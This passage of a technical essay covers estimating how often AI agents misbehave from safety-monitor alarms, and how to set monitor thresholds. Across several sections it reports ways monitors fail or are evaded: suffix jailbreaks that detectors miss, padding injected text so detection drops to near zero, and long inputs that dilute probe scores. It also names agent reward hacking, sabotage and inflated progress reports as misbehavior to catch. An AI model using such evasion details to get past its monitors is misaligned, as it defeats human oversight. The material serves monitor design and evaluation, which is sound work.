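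*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. The study used a classifier to find similar points in different reviewers' comments. The classifier's false-alarm rate was 3.2%, so whenever it marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the corrected estimate became zero. An operator who reports such a zero as "no misbehavior found" hides the method's failure. Expectation-maximisation also hides it, because its estimate is an average of probabilities and can't be negative. If the true false-alarm rate in the example were 0.9%, the expectation-maximisation estimate would just drift down towards zero.

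The interval is therefore more informative than the estimate. The same study of reviewers calculates it with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation 10,000 times on resampled data. Each round draws a new set of papers and new values for the detection and false-alarm rates, so the interval includes the uncertainty in all of them. The study resamples whole papers because pairs from the same paper tend to be alike. The equivalent for a monitor would be to resample users, because one heavy user can account for many of the bad sessions.

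*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses a Bayesian calculation instead. Correcting an automatic scorer's errors reduced a difference between two conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Because the interval includes zero, the paper concludes that the corrected result can't support a headline claim. The Bayesian method also works for a scorer that missed nothing in a small test, whereas the variance formula would treat that scorer's detection rate as 100% with no uncertainty.

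### Labelling a random sample instead

The operator could also have people label a random sample of deployed sessions and count the bad ones. For a single estimate in the running example, this is much more efficient. A sample of 38,000 sessions would contain about 38 bad ones, which gives an interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.14%. Using the same number of labels to measure the false-alarm rate leaves a margin of error wider than the base rate.

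Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is better than one from a random sample of the same size, assuming unlimited unlabelled data. For the example monitor, the base rate has to be above about 1.4%. At 0.1%, the corrected estimate has about 13 times the variance of the random-sample estimate. The correction can also do worse when neither class is rare. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none predicted the votes accurately enough for the correction to do better than a random sample. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

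A third option, prediction-powered inference, combines the two. It takes the share of all traffic that the monitor flags and subtracts the monitor's average error on a labelled random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimator has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, starts with the estimate from the labelled sample and adjusts it using the monitor's output, with a smaller adjustment when the monitor is less accurate. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to the running example, with 38,000 randomly chosen labelled sessions and unlimited unlabelled traffic.

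| Method | 95% margin around 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.11 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.10 points |
| Random sample alone | ±0.03 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.03 points |

Basic prediction-powered inference does worse than ignoring the monitor, because each false alarm in the labelled sample adds noise. PPI++ avoids this by giving the monitor a weight of about 8%, but it reduces the variance of the random-sample estimate by only 7%. Knowing which randomly chosen sessions raised an alarm adds little information when most alarms are false.

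The monitor is more useful for deciding which sessions to label. If reviewers already read all 1,089 alarms each day, they find 90 true ones. Dividing by the 90% detection rate gives an estimate of 100 bad sessions. If that detection rate is right, one day's reviews give an interval of about 0.08% to 0.12% for the base rate. That is better than labelling 38,000 random sessions, and the false-alarm rate no longer matters because the reviewers have removed the false alarms. But the estimate still depends on the detection rate. If the monitor catches only 45% of the misbehavior, the true base rate is twice the estimate, and an operator can discover this only by auditing unflagged sessions.

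The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen estimator is that the operator can reuse its labelled data. To get a margin of 0.05 percentage points in the example, it needs about 190,000 labelled benign sessions, but only once. Random sampling needs about 15,000 labels for the same margin, but each estimate requires new labels from current traffic. After about a dozen estimates, the Rogan-Gladen estimator would need fewer labels overall, provided there is plenty of traffic and the false-alarm rate stays constant to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but few operators could be sure the rate is that stable.

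### Base rates that drift

The base rate can change when a company updates an agent, when users find a new way to misuse it, or when an attack becomes popular. An operator can track such changes by repeating the estimate on a trailing window, such as the last week or month of traffic. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window reduces random error because it includes more sessions, but takes longer to reflect a change. In the example, even if the operator knew both error rates exactly, the estimate from one day's alarms would have a margin of 0.07 points. A week would reduce that to about 0.03 points and a month to about 0.01.

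*From case counts to probability sampling* simulates this kind of tracking for an epidemic, with weekly Rogan-Gladen estimates over a year. The estimator is unbiased in large samples if the test's detection and false-alarm rates stay constant.

Under that condition, changes in the base rate are easier to measure than its level. A small error in the operator's false-alarm rate shifts every week's estimate by nearly the same amount, so it nearly cancels when two weeks are compared. If the example's base rate doubles to 0.2%, the monitor raises 1,178 alarms a day instead of 1,089. Random variation has a standard deviation of about 33 alarms a day, so a single day is weak evidence. Over a week there are about 620 extra alarms, five times the standard error of the difference between two weeks. This assumes that sessions are independent, and a few heavy users could make the real variation larger.

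Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases the average estimate upward. At a base rate of 0.01%, about 39% of the example's daily estimates would be negative by chance, even if the error rates were known exactly. An operator who set these to zero and averaged the results would get about 0.02%, twice the true rate. Keeping the negative values gives the right average.

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that receives a small batch of unlabelled cases in each round, estimates the class shares with black-box shift estimation, and uses them to update the classifier. Because nobody knows in advance how fast the shares will change, the system combines several learners that adapt at different speeds. The gap between its total loss and that of an ideal learner with the best model in every round grows at most in proportion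 to *V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of rounds and *V* is the total change in the class shares. If *V* stays the same and the number of rounds grows eightfold, the bound on the average gap per round halves.

That guarantee holds only if nothing but the class shares changes, and the same is true of any trend in the estimates. If the base rate stays at 0.1% and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.09%, the example monitor also raises about 1,178 alarms a day. The Rogan-Gladen estimate then doubles, and the alarm count alone is not enough to tell this from a real doubling of misbehavior.

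## Checking that only the base rate has changed

The example monitor's alarms can rise from 1,089 to about 1,180 a day because of more misbehavior or more false alarms. Misbehavior can also double without any rise in alarms, as the last row of this table shows.

| What changed | True alarms | False alarms | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| Base rate rises to 0.2% | 180 | 998 | 1,178 | 15.3% |
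| False-alarm rate rises to 1.09% | 90 | 1,089 | 1,179 | 7.6% |
| Base rate rises to 0.2% and detection rate falls to 45% | 90 | 998 | 1,088 | 8.3% |

The precision formula, the score correction and the base-rate estimators all assume label shift. This assumption fails if the scores of benign sessions, bad sessions or both are distributed differently in deployment than in the test.

Lipton and colleagues defend label shift with an example from medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. A disease should cause the same symptoms in each patient whether it is rare or common. But a test's error rates often change from one group of patients to another, a problem that David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978 and that medical researchers call the spectrum effect. A test can look excellent when researchers try it on very sick patients and healthy volunteers, then do much worse on patients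 with early disease and people who have a different illness with similar symptoms.

In 1992 Mark Lachs and colleagues measured the effect in a urine test for infection. Among patients whose doctors had thought an infection likely, the test detected 92% of infections and gave false alarms for 58% of the uninfected. Among the other patients, it detected 56% of infections and gave false alarms for 22% of the uninfected. Both error rates differed between the groups, as did the base rate. Testing a monitor on flagrant staged sabotage and simple benign tasks is like trying a medical test on the very sick and the healthy.

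### Benign traffic unlike the test set

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it should refuse. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether jailbreak detectors keep their false-alarm rates when they move from curated prompts to real ones. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran the detectors on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer of a model with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. Its false-alarm rate on ToxicChat was 11.6% with Llama 3, 23.6% with Llama 2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

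At the example service, a false-alarm rate of 23.6% instead of 5% would mean about 23,600 false alarms a day instead of 5,000. The threshold came from only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance alone could have put the true rate as high as about 9%, but all four results are above that. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the false-alarm rate was lower, so the sample size doesn't explain the failure. A more likely reason is that MTK's stored benign examples included other Dolly prompts, and Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. Other detectors also exceeded 5%. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model did so.

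A monitor can also learn something that separates good from bad only in the test data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. The standard test compares the moment after the agent reads an injection with other moments in the same runs. Standard probes had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on this test, but a simple classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths scored 0.91 to 0.98.

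Kale and Vishwanath then tried the probes on harmless cases that matched the attacks more closely. In applications that the probes were trained on, the median probe flagged 80% of cases taken from the same moment of the same task as an attack but without the injection, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. For a second kind of probe, adding such cases to the benign training data cut these rates from 59% to 17% and from 95% to 11%. A developer can run the same two tests before deployment. If a classifier that uses only lengths and positions does almost as well as the monitor, the test set can't show that the monitor detects misbehavior.

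In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026), the benign cases changed because users asked for different things. Xiao tested a guardrail meant to catch injected instructions that spread from one email agent to the next. The guardrail flags any reply that closely resembles the text of emails the agent has retrieved. Using 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, Xiao chose a strict threshold that flagged none of them. At that threshold, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 new legitimate replies from GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%).

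With no alarms in 192 cases, the true false-alarm rate was probably below 2%, so chance doesn't explain the increase. Both the wording of the requests and the format of the emails had changed, and the experiment can't separate their effects. An earlier run in which the new replies used the same request templates produced no false alarms. Half of the legitimate tasks required the agent to quote or reuse an email, which naturally produces text similar to the email. The guardrail's operator would see more alarms whenever more users asked for quotations, even without attacks. At the strict threshold, the guardrail also detected only one of the 19 GPT-6 Luna replies that spread the instructions.

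### Misbehavior unlike the staged cases

When Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold using real users' prompts, MTK had a false-alarm rate of 3.2% with Llama 3 and detected an average of 74% of jailbreaks across twelve types. It detected 95.6% of AutoDAN jailbreaks but only 0.2% of SAA jailbreaks, which add a specially constructed suffix to the request. In a further test with 850 different harmful requests, it detected 96.9% without the suffix and 0.7% with it.

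Suppose an operator relied on the 74% average, but every attack in deployment was SAA. The monitor would flag these attacks less often than benign prompts, so the corrected base-rate estimate would be slightly below zero no matter how common the attacks were.

Adding the missing attack to the detector's examples doesn't always solve the problem. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's stored malicious prompts with ones resembling SAA. With Llama 3, detection of SAA rose to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack types fell from 79% to 73%. With Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 44% to 32%, and average detection of the other types fell from 47% to 10%. The old detection rates no longer apply after such a change, even for attacks it wasn't meant to affect.

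Agents also get new tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained three detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic benchmark, then hid the tool names in the test sessions to imitate tools the detectors had never seen. They kept the detectors' thresholds fixed. The first detector used only features of the agent's behavior, such as session length. The second also used the number of calls to each tool, and the third, a small neural network, added the order of the calls.

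| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all tools known | False alarms, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

When every tool name was hidden, the best detector became the worst. The ranking had already begun to change when about half of the tool calls used unfamiliar tools. The neural network had a special input for unknown tools, but no training session contained one, so it never learned a useful value for that input. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training largely fixed this. The false-alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, and AUROC fell only to 0.794. Hiding every name is an extreme test, and part of the reversal did not appear consistently on the other benchmark,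 AgentDojo.

Detectors failed more completely when moved to AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, and on AgentDojo their AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than chance. The detector that used tool counts flagged 22.4% of benign sessions and 22.5% of attacked ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1. Changing the threshold or correcting for the base rate cannot help such a monitor. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on part of AgentDojo, AUROC on the rest was between 0.74 and 0.996, so the attacks there were detectable.

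The text classifier's strongest evidence that an AgentDrift session was benign was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of benign training sessions and 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no benign session. Both patterns come from how the benchmarks' developers produced the data. AlignmentCheck, the prompted monitor, ranked AgentDojo sessions well without training on either benchmark, though Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo.

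An attacker can also change the bad sessions on purpose. Several of the detectors relied on the length of the text that tools returned, and the attacker writes part of that text. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected text cut the detection rate from 77% to 3% for the detector with tool counts, and from 68% to zero for the neural network. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent. Because all the attacks in these experiments were staged, the results show how much one set of staged attacks can differ from another, but not how much either set differs from misbehavior that arises during ordinary work.

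### One change can break either half

*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, shows that the same kind of change can have opposite effects. One detector missed far more attacks when the text was code, while its false-alarm rate stayed low. Another still caught the attacks in code but raised many more false alarms on legal text. A single F1 score for performance on new subjects hid both failures.

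Longer inputs had a similar effect on the three probes for cyberattack requests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The developers trained them on short prompts and tested them on both short prompts and very long ones, most of which were filled with code.

| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Misses, short | Misses, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole input | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
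| Attention (a learned weighted average) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0.0% |

Averaging the scores dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the maximum avoids this, but a long input has many more tokens that could score high by accident. An operator would quickly notice an 82% false-alarm rate. The failure of the other two probes would be harder to notice, because they would raise fewer alarms, which would look like a drop in misbehavior.

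### Comparing the scores with the predicted mixture

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that nobody can verify an assumption such as label shift without labels from the new data. Unlabelled scores can still show that the assumption is false, and they take almost no effort to collect, so they are a sensible place to start.

Under label shift, the histogram of deployed scores has to be a mixture of the two histograms from the test, one for bad sessions and one for benign ones. Only the proportions can change. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this into a statistical test:

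1. Try every base rate from 0 to 1 and find the mixture whose cumulative distribution is closest to that of the deployed scores.
2. Record the largest remaining gap between the two curves.
3. Simulate many datasets of the same size for which the assumption holds, and calculate the gap for each.
4. Reject the assumption if the real gap is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

Deployed scores can pass this test even when more than the base rate has changed. Vaz and colleagues give an extreme example in which deployed benign cases score exactly like the bad cases in the labelled data. A mixture that is 100% bad then fits perfectly. A milder version could easily happen to a monitor. Suppose the example service adds a security-testing feature, and 100 benign sessions a day now score like staged attacks. A mixture with a base rate of 0.2% fits the scores, so the test passes and the estimated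 base rate doubles.

The test also detects almost no changes in the bad sessions when they are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, even a complete change in their scores moves the cumulative curve by at most 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a gap that small would take nearly two million sessions, even if the operator knew the benign distribution exactly. Changes in benign scores are easier to detect, but with 1,000 labelled benign sessions the gap still has to be about four percentage points. The false-alarm rate could therefore rise from 1% to 4% without the test detecting it. A separate check of the highest scores is worthwhile because small gaps matter most there.

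An operator can also track the alarms at two thresholds. The stricter threshold from the earlier example, which catches 50% of bad sessions and flags 0.01% of benign ones, raises about 60 alarms a day at a base rate of 0.1% and about 110 if misbehavior doubles. If the extra alarms come from benign sessions that score just above the ordinary threshold, the stricter count stays near 60. But the security-testing sessions would raise both counts, as real attacks would, so someone has to read the flagged sessions to tell tests from attacks.

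### Labelling a sample of alarms

The next check compares the precision of real alarms with the predicted precision. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen alarms from the example monitor, they should find about 25 true ones. By chance they might find anywhere from 16 to 34, so the sample would reveal a large error in the prediction but not a small one. At half an hour per alarm, this takes 150 hours. The sample has to be random because the highest-scoring alarms are more likely to be true.

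This check can distinguish between the two explanations for a rise to about 1,180 alarms. About 46 of the 300 alarms should be true if the base rate has doubled, compared with about 23 if benign sessions have changed instead. If the security-testing feature caused the rise, reviewers would see that the extra alarms came from benign sessions.

When the observed precision differs from the prediction, the operator still has to work out whether the base rate, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate has changed. Precision can also match the prediction when more than one of these rates has changed. If the base rate doubles while the detection rate halves, as in the last row of the first table, the number of alarms and their precision stay almost the same. Reviewers would still find that about 8.3% of alarms were correct, as predicted, but the monitor would miss 110 bad sessions a day instead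 of 10.

### Measuring the false-alarm rate again

The same labels give an up-to-date false-alarm rate. If 91.7% of 1,089 alarms are false, there are about 999 false alarms among roughly 99,900 benign sessions, a rate of 1%. Reviewers don't have to read the unflagged sessions for this, because so few sessions are bad that the number of benign ones is almost the same as the total. Labelling only 300 of the alarms adds an uncertainty of about 0.03 percentage points to the rate.

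An overall rate may not show where a change came from, so the operator should also calculate the rate separately for each product, session length and set of tools. Suppose a new feature accounts for 5% of benign sessions and has a false-alarm rate of 3%, while the rate elsewhere is still 1%. The overall rate is then 1.1%, enough to double the estimated base rate. The new feature's separate rate would show that it caused the increase.

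Recent traffic from the same service is the best source for this measurement. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds carried over more reliably, though not exactly, between the two collections of real users' prompts than from curated prompts to either collection. Kale and Vishwanath found that the standard probes had learned the wrong things, and that setting the threshold on an application's own normal traffic hid most of the resulting harm.

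Counting every alarm as false would remove the need for labelling, but it would make the estimated base rate zero. At the stricter threshold, where 50 of the 60 daily alarms are true, it would also multiply the estimated false-alarm rate by six.

A monitor can have the correct false-alarm rate but detect much less misbehavior than before. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold on real prompts, the false-alarm rate with Llama 2 fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, but the average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57%. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions from a domain with unfamiliar tools, and the neural network's detection rate fell to between 12% and 27%. In both cases, an operator who looked only at benign traffic would have thought the monitor was working again.

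### Splitting the results by type of misbehavior

A detection rate can be wrong because the mix of misbehavior has changed. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe the same problem in ecology. Researchers count plankton in photographs by broad group, and a group often grows because one species within it has become more common. The group then looks different on average, even though each species still looks the same. If the researchers counted each species separately, the label shift assumption would hold.

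To account for a change in the mix of misbehavior, developers can measure the monitor's detection rate for each type and sort the confirmed alarms by type. Suppose the monitor catches 98% of reward hacking and 50% of sabotage. Its average is 90% on a test set with five cases of reward hacking for each case of sabotage. If deployment has 100 bad sessions a day, split evenly between the two types, reviewers will confirm 49 cases of reward hacking and 25 of sabotage. Dividing the total of 74 by the 90% average gives an estimate of about 82 bad sessions. Dividing each count by its own detection rate gives the correct number, 50 of each.

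This method is imprecise when counts are small: 25 confirmed alarms give the amount of sabotage only to within about 40%. It also assumes that sabotage in deployment is as easy to detect as the staged sabotage, which an attacker can make false by padding an injected text, without creating a new type. The definition of misbehavior must also stay the same. If reviewers start counting an agent's exaggerated progress reports as misbehavior, the old detection rate no longer applies.

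González and colleagues tested several base-rate estimators on product reviews under different kinds of change. Many worked well when only the base rate changed but not under other changes, and none could handle every kind. A more sophisticated estimator therefore can't replace these checks. Even together, the checks can't reveal a type of misbehavior that the monitor never flags, because it produces no alarms for reviewers to sort. The operator can find it only by searching the sessions that the monitor didn't flag.

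## Setting the threshold and the number of alarms

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more misbehavior. An operator can choose the threshold by capping the false-alarm rate, by aiming for a certain precision, or by minimising the expected loss from errors.

To cap the false-alarm rate, the operator scores a sample of benign sessions and picks the threshold that only the permitted share of them reach. The number of reviewers often determines the cap. Ten people working eight hours a day, at half an hour per alarm, can read 160 alarms a day, so in the running example the false-alarm rate has to be below 0.16%. Setting the threshold this way requires no bad sessions and no estimate of the base rate. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) also train the detector without bad examples, by flagging inputs whose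 activations differ from those of safe inputs. An operator with no bad examples can control the false-alarm rate but can't tell how much misbehavior the monitor catches.

Setting a target precision limits the share of false alarms, which waste a reviewer's time or interrupt a user for nothing. Minimising cost means flagging a session when its corrected probability of misbehavior is above the cut-off from Elkan's cost rule. Both methods need the base rate, but they respond differently when it changes.

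| Method | What the operator has to know | If misbehavior becomes ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on false alarms | Scores of benign sessions | The threshold stays the same and precision falls almost tenfold |
| Target precision | Detection rate, false-alarm rate and base rate | The permitted false-alarm rate falls at least tenfold |
| Expected cost | Corrected probabilities and the cost of each error | A session needs ten times as much evidence to raise an alarm |

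Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses a version of the cost method. It chooses each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates, the relative weight of a single miss and a single false alarm depends on the base rate. In the running example, one percentage point of false alarms is 999 sessions and ten points of misses is 10 sessions. Both add the same amount to the weighted average, so one miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms, even though the weight on the false-alarm rate is ten times larger. An operator who borrows published weights should first convert them to counts.

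Precision is an average over all alarms, so an alarm just above the threshold is less likely to be true than the average alarm. Suppose, as before, that a stricter threshold catches 50 bad sessions a day and raises 10 false alarms. Lowering it to the example monitor's usual threshold adds 40 true alarms and 989 false ones, or about 25 false alarms for each true one. Lowering it is worthwhile only if missing a bad session is worse than about 25 wasted reviews.

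An operator can also use both thresholds. The service could pause sessions that reach the stricter one, where 83% of alarms are true, and queue the other 1,029 flagged sessions for review. It would then pause only about ten sessions a day by mistake.

### The false-alarm rate for a target precision

Rearranging the precision formula gives the highest false-alarm rate that a target precision *q* allows:

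*f* = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

For at least half the alarms to be true, false alarms can't outnumber true ones. The example monitor raises 90 true alarms a day, so it can raise at most 90 false ones among 99,900 benign sessions. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, about one-eleventh of its actual rate of 1%. The table gives the highest false-alarm rate allowed for other target shares of true alarms, assuming a detection rate of 90%.

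| Target precision | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6% | 0.36% | 0.036% |
| 50% | 0.91% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 80% | 0.23% | 0.023% | 0.0023% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.010% | 0.0010% |

These figures are optimistic if the operator reaches them by raising the threshold, because the detection rate falls too. How far it falls depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of good and bad sessions follow two bell curves of equal width. A monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions at a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch only 69% at 0.09%, and 43% of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the operator would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.065%, where the monitor would catch 65% of bad sessions. The service would then get about 65 true and 65 false alarms a day, instead of 90 true and 999 false.

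### What a low false-alarm rate costs in detection

Real monitors can catch less at a strict threshold than the bell curves predict. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals, each on four language models, with thresholds meant to hold false alarms to 1%. None of the sixteen detector-model pairs caught more than an average of 41.6% of jailbreaks across twelve types, although the mean AUROC was as high as 0.962.

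The combination that caught the most misbehavior did not have the highest AUROC. The table compares two detectors on Llama 3.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

If the two score distributions were bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.962 would mean a detection rate of about 57% at a 1% false-alarm rate, more than three times MTK's actual rate. An operator who chose MTK for its AUROC, or for its detection rate at 5% false alarms, would have the worse detector at 1%. Even the linear probe would raise about 42 true alarms and 999 false ones a day in the running example, for a precision of 4%.

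A small change in the threshold can also change the detection rate sharply. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA jailbreaks, which use a specially constructed suffix, at a measured false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. This happened because the SAA prompts had almost identical scores. Before choosing a threshold, an operator should therefore check the detection rate for each type of misbehavior at slightly higher and lower thresholds.

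### Verifying a low false-alarm rate

Tehabsim and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 benign prompts from real users. That is enough to check a false alarm rate of 5%, but at a rate of 0.09% they would expect less than one false alarm. Even if the monitor raised none, its true rate could still be several times 0.09%.

When a test produces no false alarms, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true false-alarm rate. If the true rate is *f*, the probability of no false alarms in *n* independent benign sessions is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This probability drops to 5% when *f* is about 3 / *n*, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 / *n*. After 500 benign sessions without a false alarm, the limit is 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.09%, the operator needs about 3,300 benign sessions without a false alarm.

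A monitor that only just meets the target will usually fail this test, because the test allows no false alarms and the monitor should raise about three in 3,300 sessions. Even a monitor with half the target rate would have only a 22% chance of passing. A larger test can allow some false alarms. With 10 in about 18,800 sessions, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is also 0.09%. If many of the sessions come from the same few users, the operator needs more sessions, because those from the same user aren't independent.

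Live traffic is the easiest place to find that many sessions. The operator can run the monitor without acting on its alarms and have people read everything it flags. At a precision of one half and a detection rate of 90%, the monitor would raise 180 alarms on one day of the example service's traffic, which would take about 90 hours to read. From the 90 false alarms among them, the operator could estimate that the false-alarm rate is between about 0.07% and 0.11%.

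### Setting a threshold by rank

An operator can also set a threshold that comes with a bound on the false-alarm rate, whatever the shape of the scores. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, did this for a monitor that warns when an agent is about to fail at its task. The benign cases in their tests were successful runs. For misbehavior, the same method works like this, where *α* is the cap on false alarms:

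1. Run the monitor on *n* benign sessions and record each session's highest score.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and call it *k*.
4. Set the threshold just above the *k*-th lowest score. If *k* is larger than *n*, raise no alarms at all.

If new benign sessions are like those in the sample, the next one is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of scoring above the *k*-th score is at most (*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1), which is never more than *α*. To cap this chance at 0.09%, the sample must contain at least 1,111 benign sessions. With 1,000, *k* is larger than *n* and the monitor never raises an alarm.

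The bound holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so the false-alarm rate at any one threshold can exceed it. With exactly 1,111 sessions, the threshold is just above the highest benign score. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.27%, three times the cap.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares an average guarantee of this kind with a stricter one, in which the false-alarm rate stays below the cap for a chosen share of possible samples, such as 95%. The stricter method calculates an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate at each candidate threshold, then picks the most sensitive threshold whose limit is within the cap. For a cap of 0.09%, this method needs at least 3,300 benign sessions. Both kinds of threshold kept false alarms within their targets in tests on mathematical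 reasoning and harmful conversations. The lowest target in one of those experiments was 5%, so the results provide little evidence about rates as low as 0.09%.

*PrefixGuard* shows how a guarantee that holds on average can miss its target in practice. With a cap of 10%, its monitors had false-alarm rates between 10.8% and 13.1% on one benchmark of customer-service tasks, depending on how many steps ahead they tried to predict failure. The monitors all used the same calibration and test runs, so a single unlucky split of the data could explain why every rate was above the cap.

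### Monitors that never raise an alarm

When many sessions have the same score, the rank method can also produce a monitor that never raises an alarm. Huang and colleagues trained 48 finite-state machines to compare with their own method. Each machine sorts every point in a run into one of its states, which are capped at 8 to 64 depending on the machine, and gives each state a single risk score. With a 10% cap on false alarms, 25 of the 48 machines raised no alarm on any test run.

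This happened because many runs had the same score. In a related set of machines, the calibration data for one benchmark had 136 successful runs, and the cap allowed at most 12 of them to score above the threshold. But between 15 and 62 of these runs reached the highest-risk state and so tied for the highest score. The threshold had to exclude all of them, which put it above any score the machine could give. *PrefixGuard*'s main monitor avoided the problem because it gave almost every run a different score.

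These machines could still rank runs by risk fairly well, so a test of ranking alone would not have shown that they raised no alarms. On another benchmark, allowing more states reduced the number of machines that raised no alarms from 13 of 24 to 1, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed by less than 0.03.

If a prompted monitor rates sessions from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of benign sessions a 10, no threshold on the rating can produce a false-alarm rate between zero and 3%. The operator could use the model's log odds instead, or average several ratings, to separate the sessions tied at 10. Flagging a random third of those sessions would also lower the false-alarm rate to 1%, but it would miss two thirds of the bad sessions rated 10.

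Rounding can also cause errors when scores are tied. In an earlier version of their test, Huang and colleagues compared scores at a lower numerical precision, which erased the tiny gap between the threshold and the score just below it. Some of the machines then raised alarms on tied scores, which inflated both their false-alarm and detection rates.

### Sessions with many steps

False alarms add up when a monitor checks every step of a session. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per step over 50 independent steps gives a rate of 4.9% per session, or about 4,900 false alarms a day in the running example. To keep the session rate at 0.09%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.0018%, or one in 55,000.

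The rank method avoids this conversion because it uses each session's highest score. It gives the right rate per session even if the steps aren't independent. But longer sessions have more chances to produce a high score, so they may account for most of the false alarms. If agents start to work on longer tasks, the operator has to set the threshold again using recent sessions.

### Adding a second monitor

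Raising a single monitor's threshold increases precision but makes it miss more bad sessions. Adding a second monitor that checks only the flagged sessions can achieve the same precision while missing fewer, because 8.3% of flagged sessions are bad in the running example, compared with 0.1% of all traffic.

Suppose the second monitor catches 90% of bad sessions, flags 5% of benign ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

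| | Bad sessions | Benign sessions | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After the first monitor | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| After the second monitor | 81 | 50 | 62% |

The second monitor raises precision from 8.3% to 62% and cuts the number of sessions that people have to read from 1,089 to 131. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.05%, which one monitor would find very hard to achieve. The second monitor reads only about 1% of the traffic, so it can be a far more expensive model. But overall detection falls from 90% to 81%, because both monitors now have to flag a bad session for it to be caught.

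A later monitor can't catch a session that an earlier one has let through, so the first monitor should have a low threshold. Suppose the operator lowers it until the monitor catches 97% of bad sessions and flags 5% of benign ones. If a second monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions it receives, the two together would catch 87%. But the second monitor would receive about five times as many benign sessions as before, and its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% to keep precision at 62%.

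An operator who cares more about misses can run both monitors on all traffic and raise an alarm if either one flags a session. If the monitors' errors are independent, this would catch 99% of the bad sessions but also flag about 6% of the benign ones, and only 1.6% of alarms would be true.

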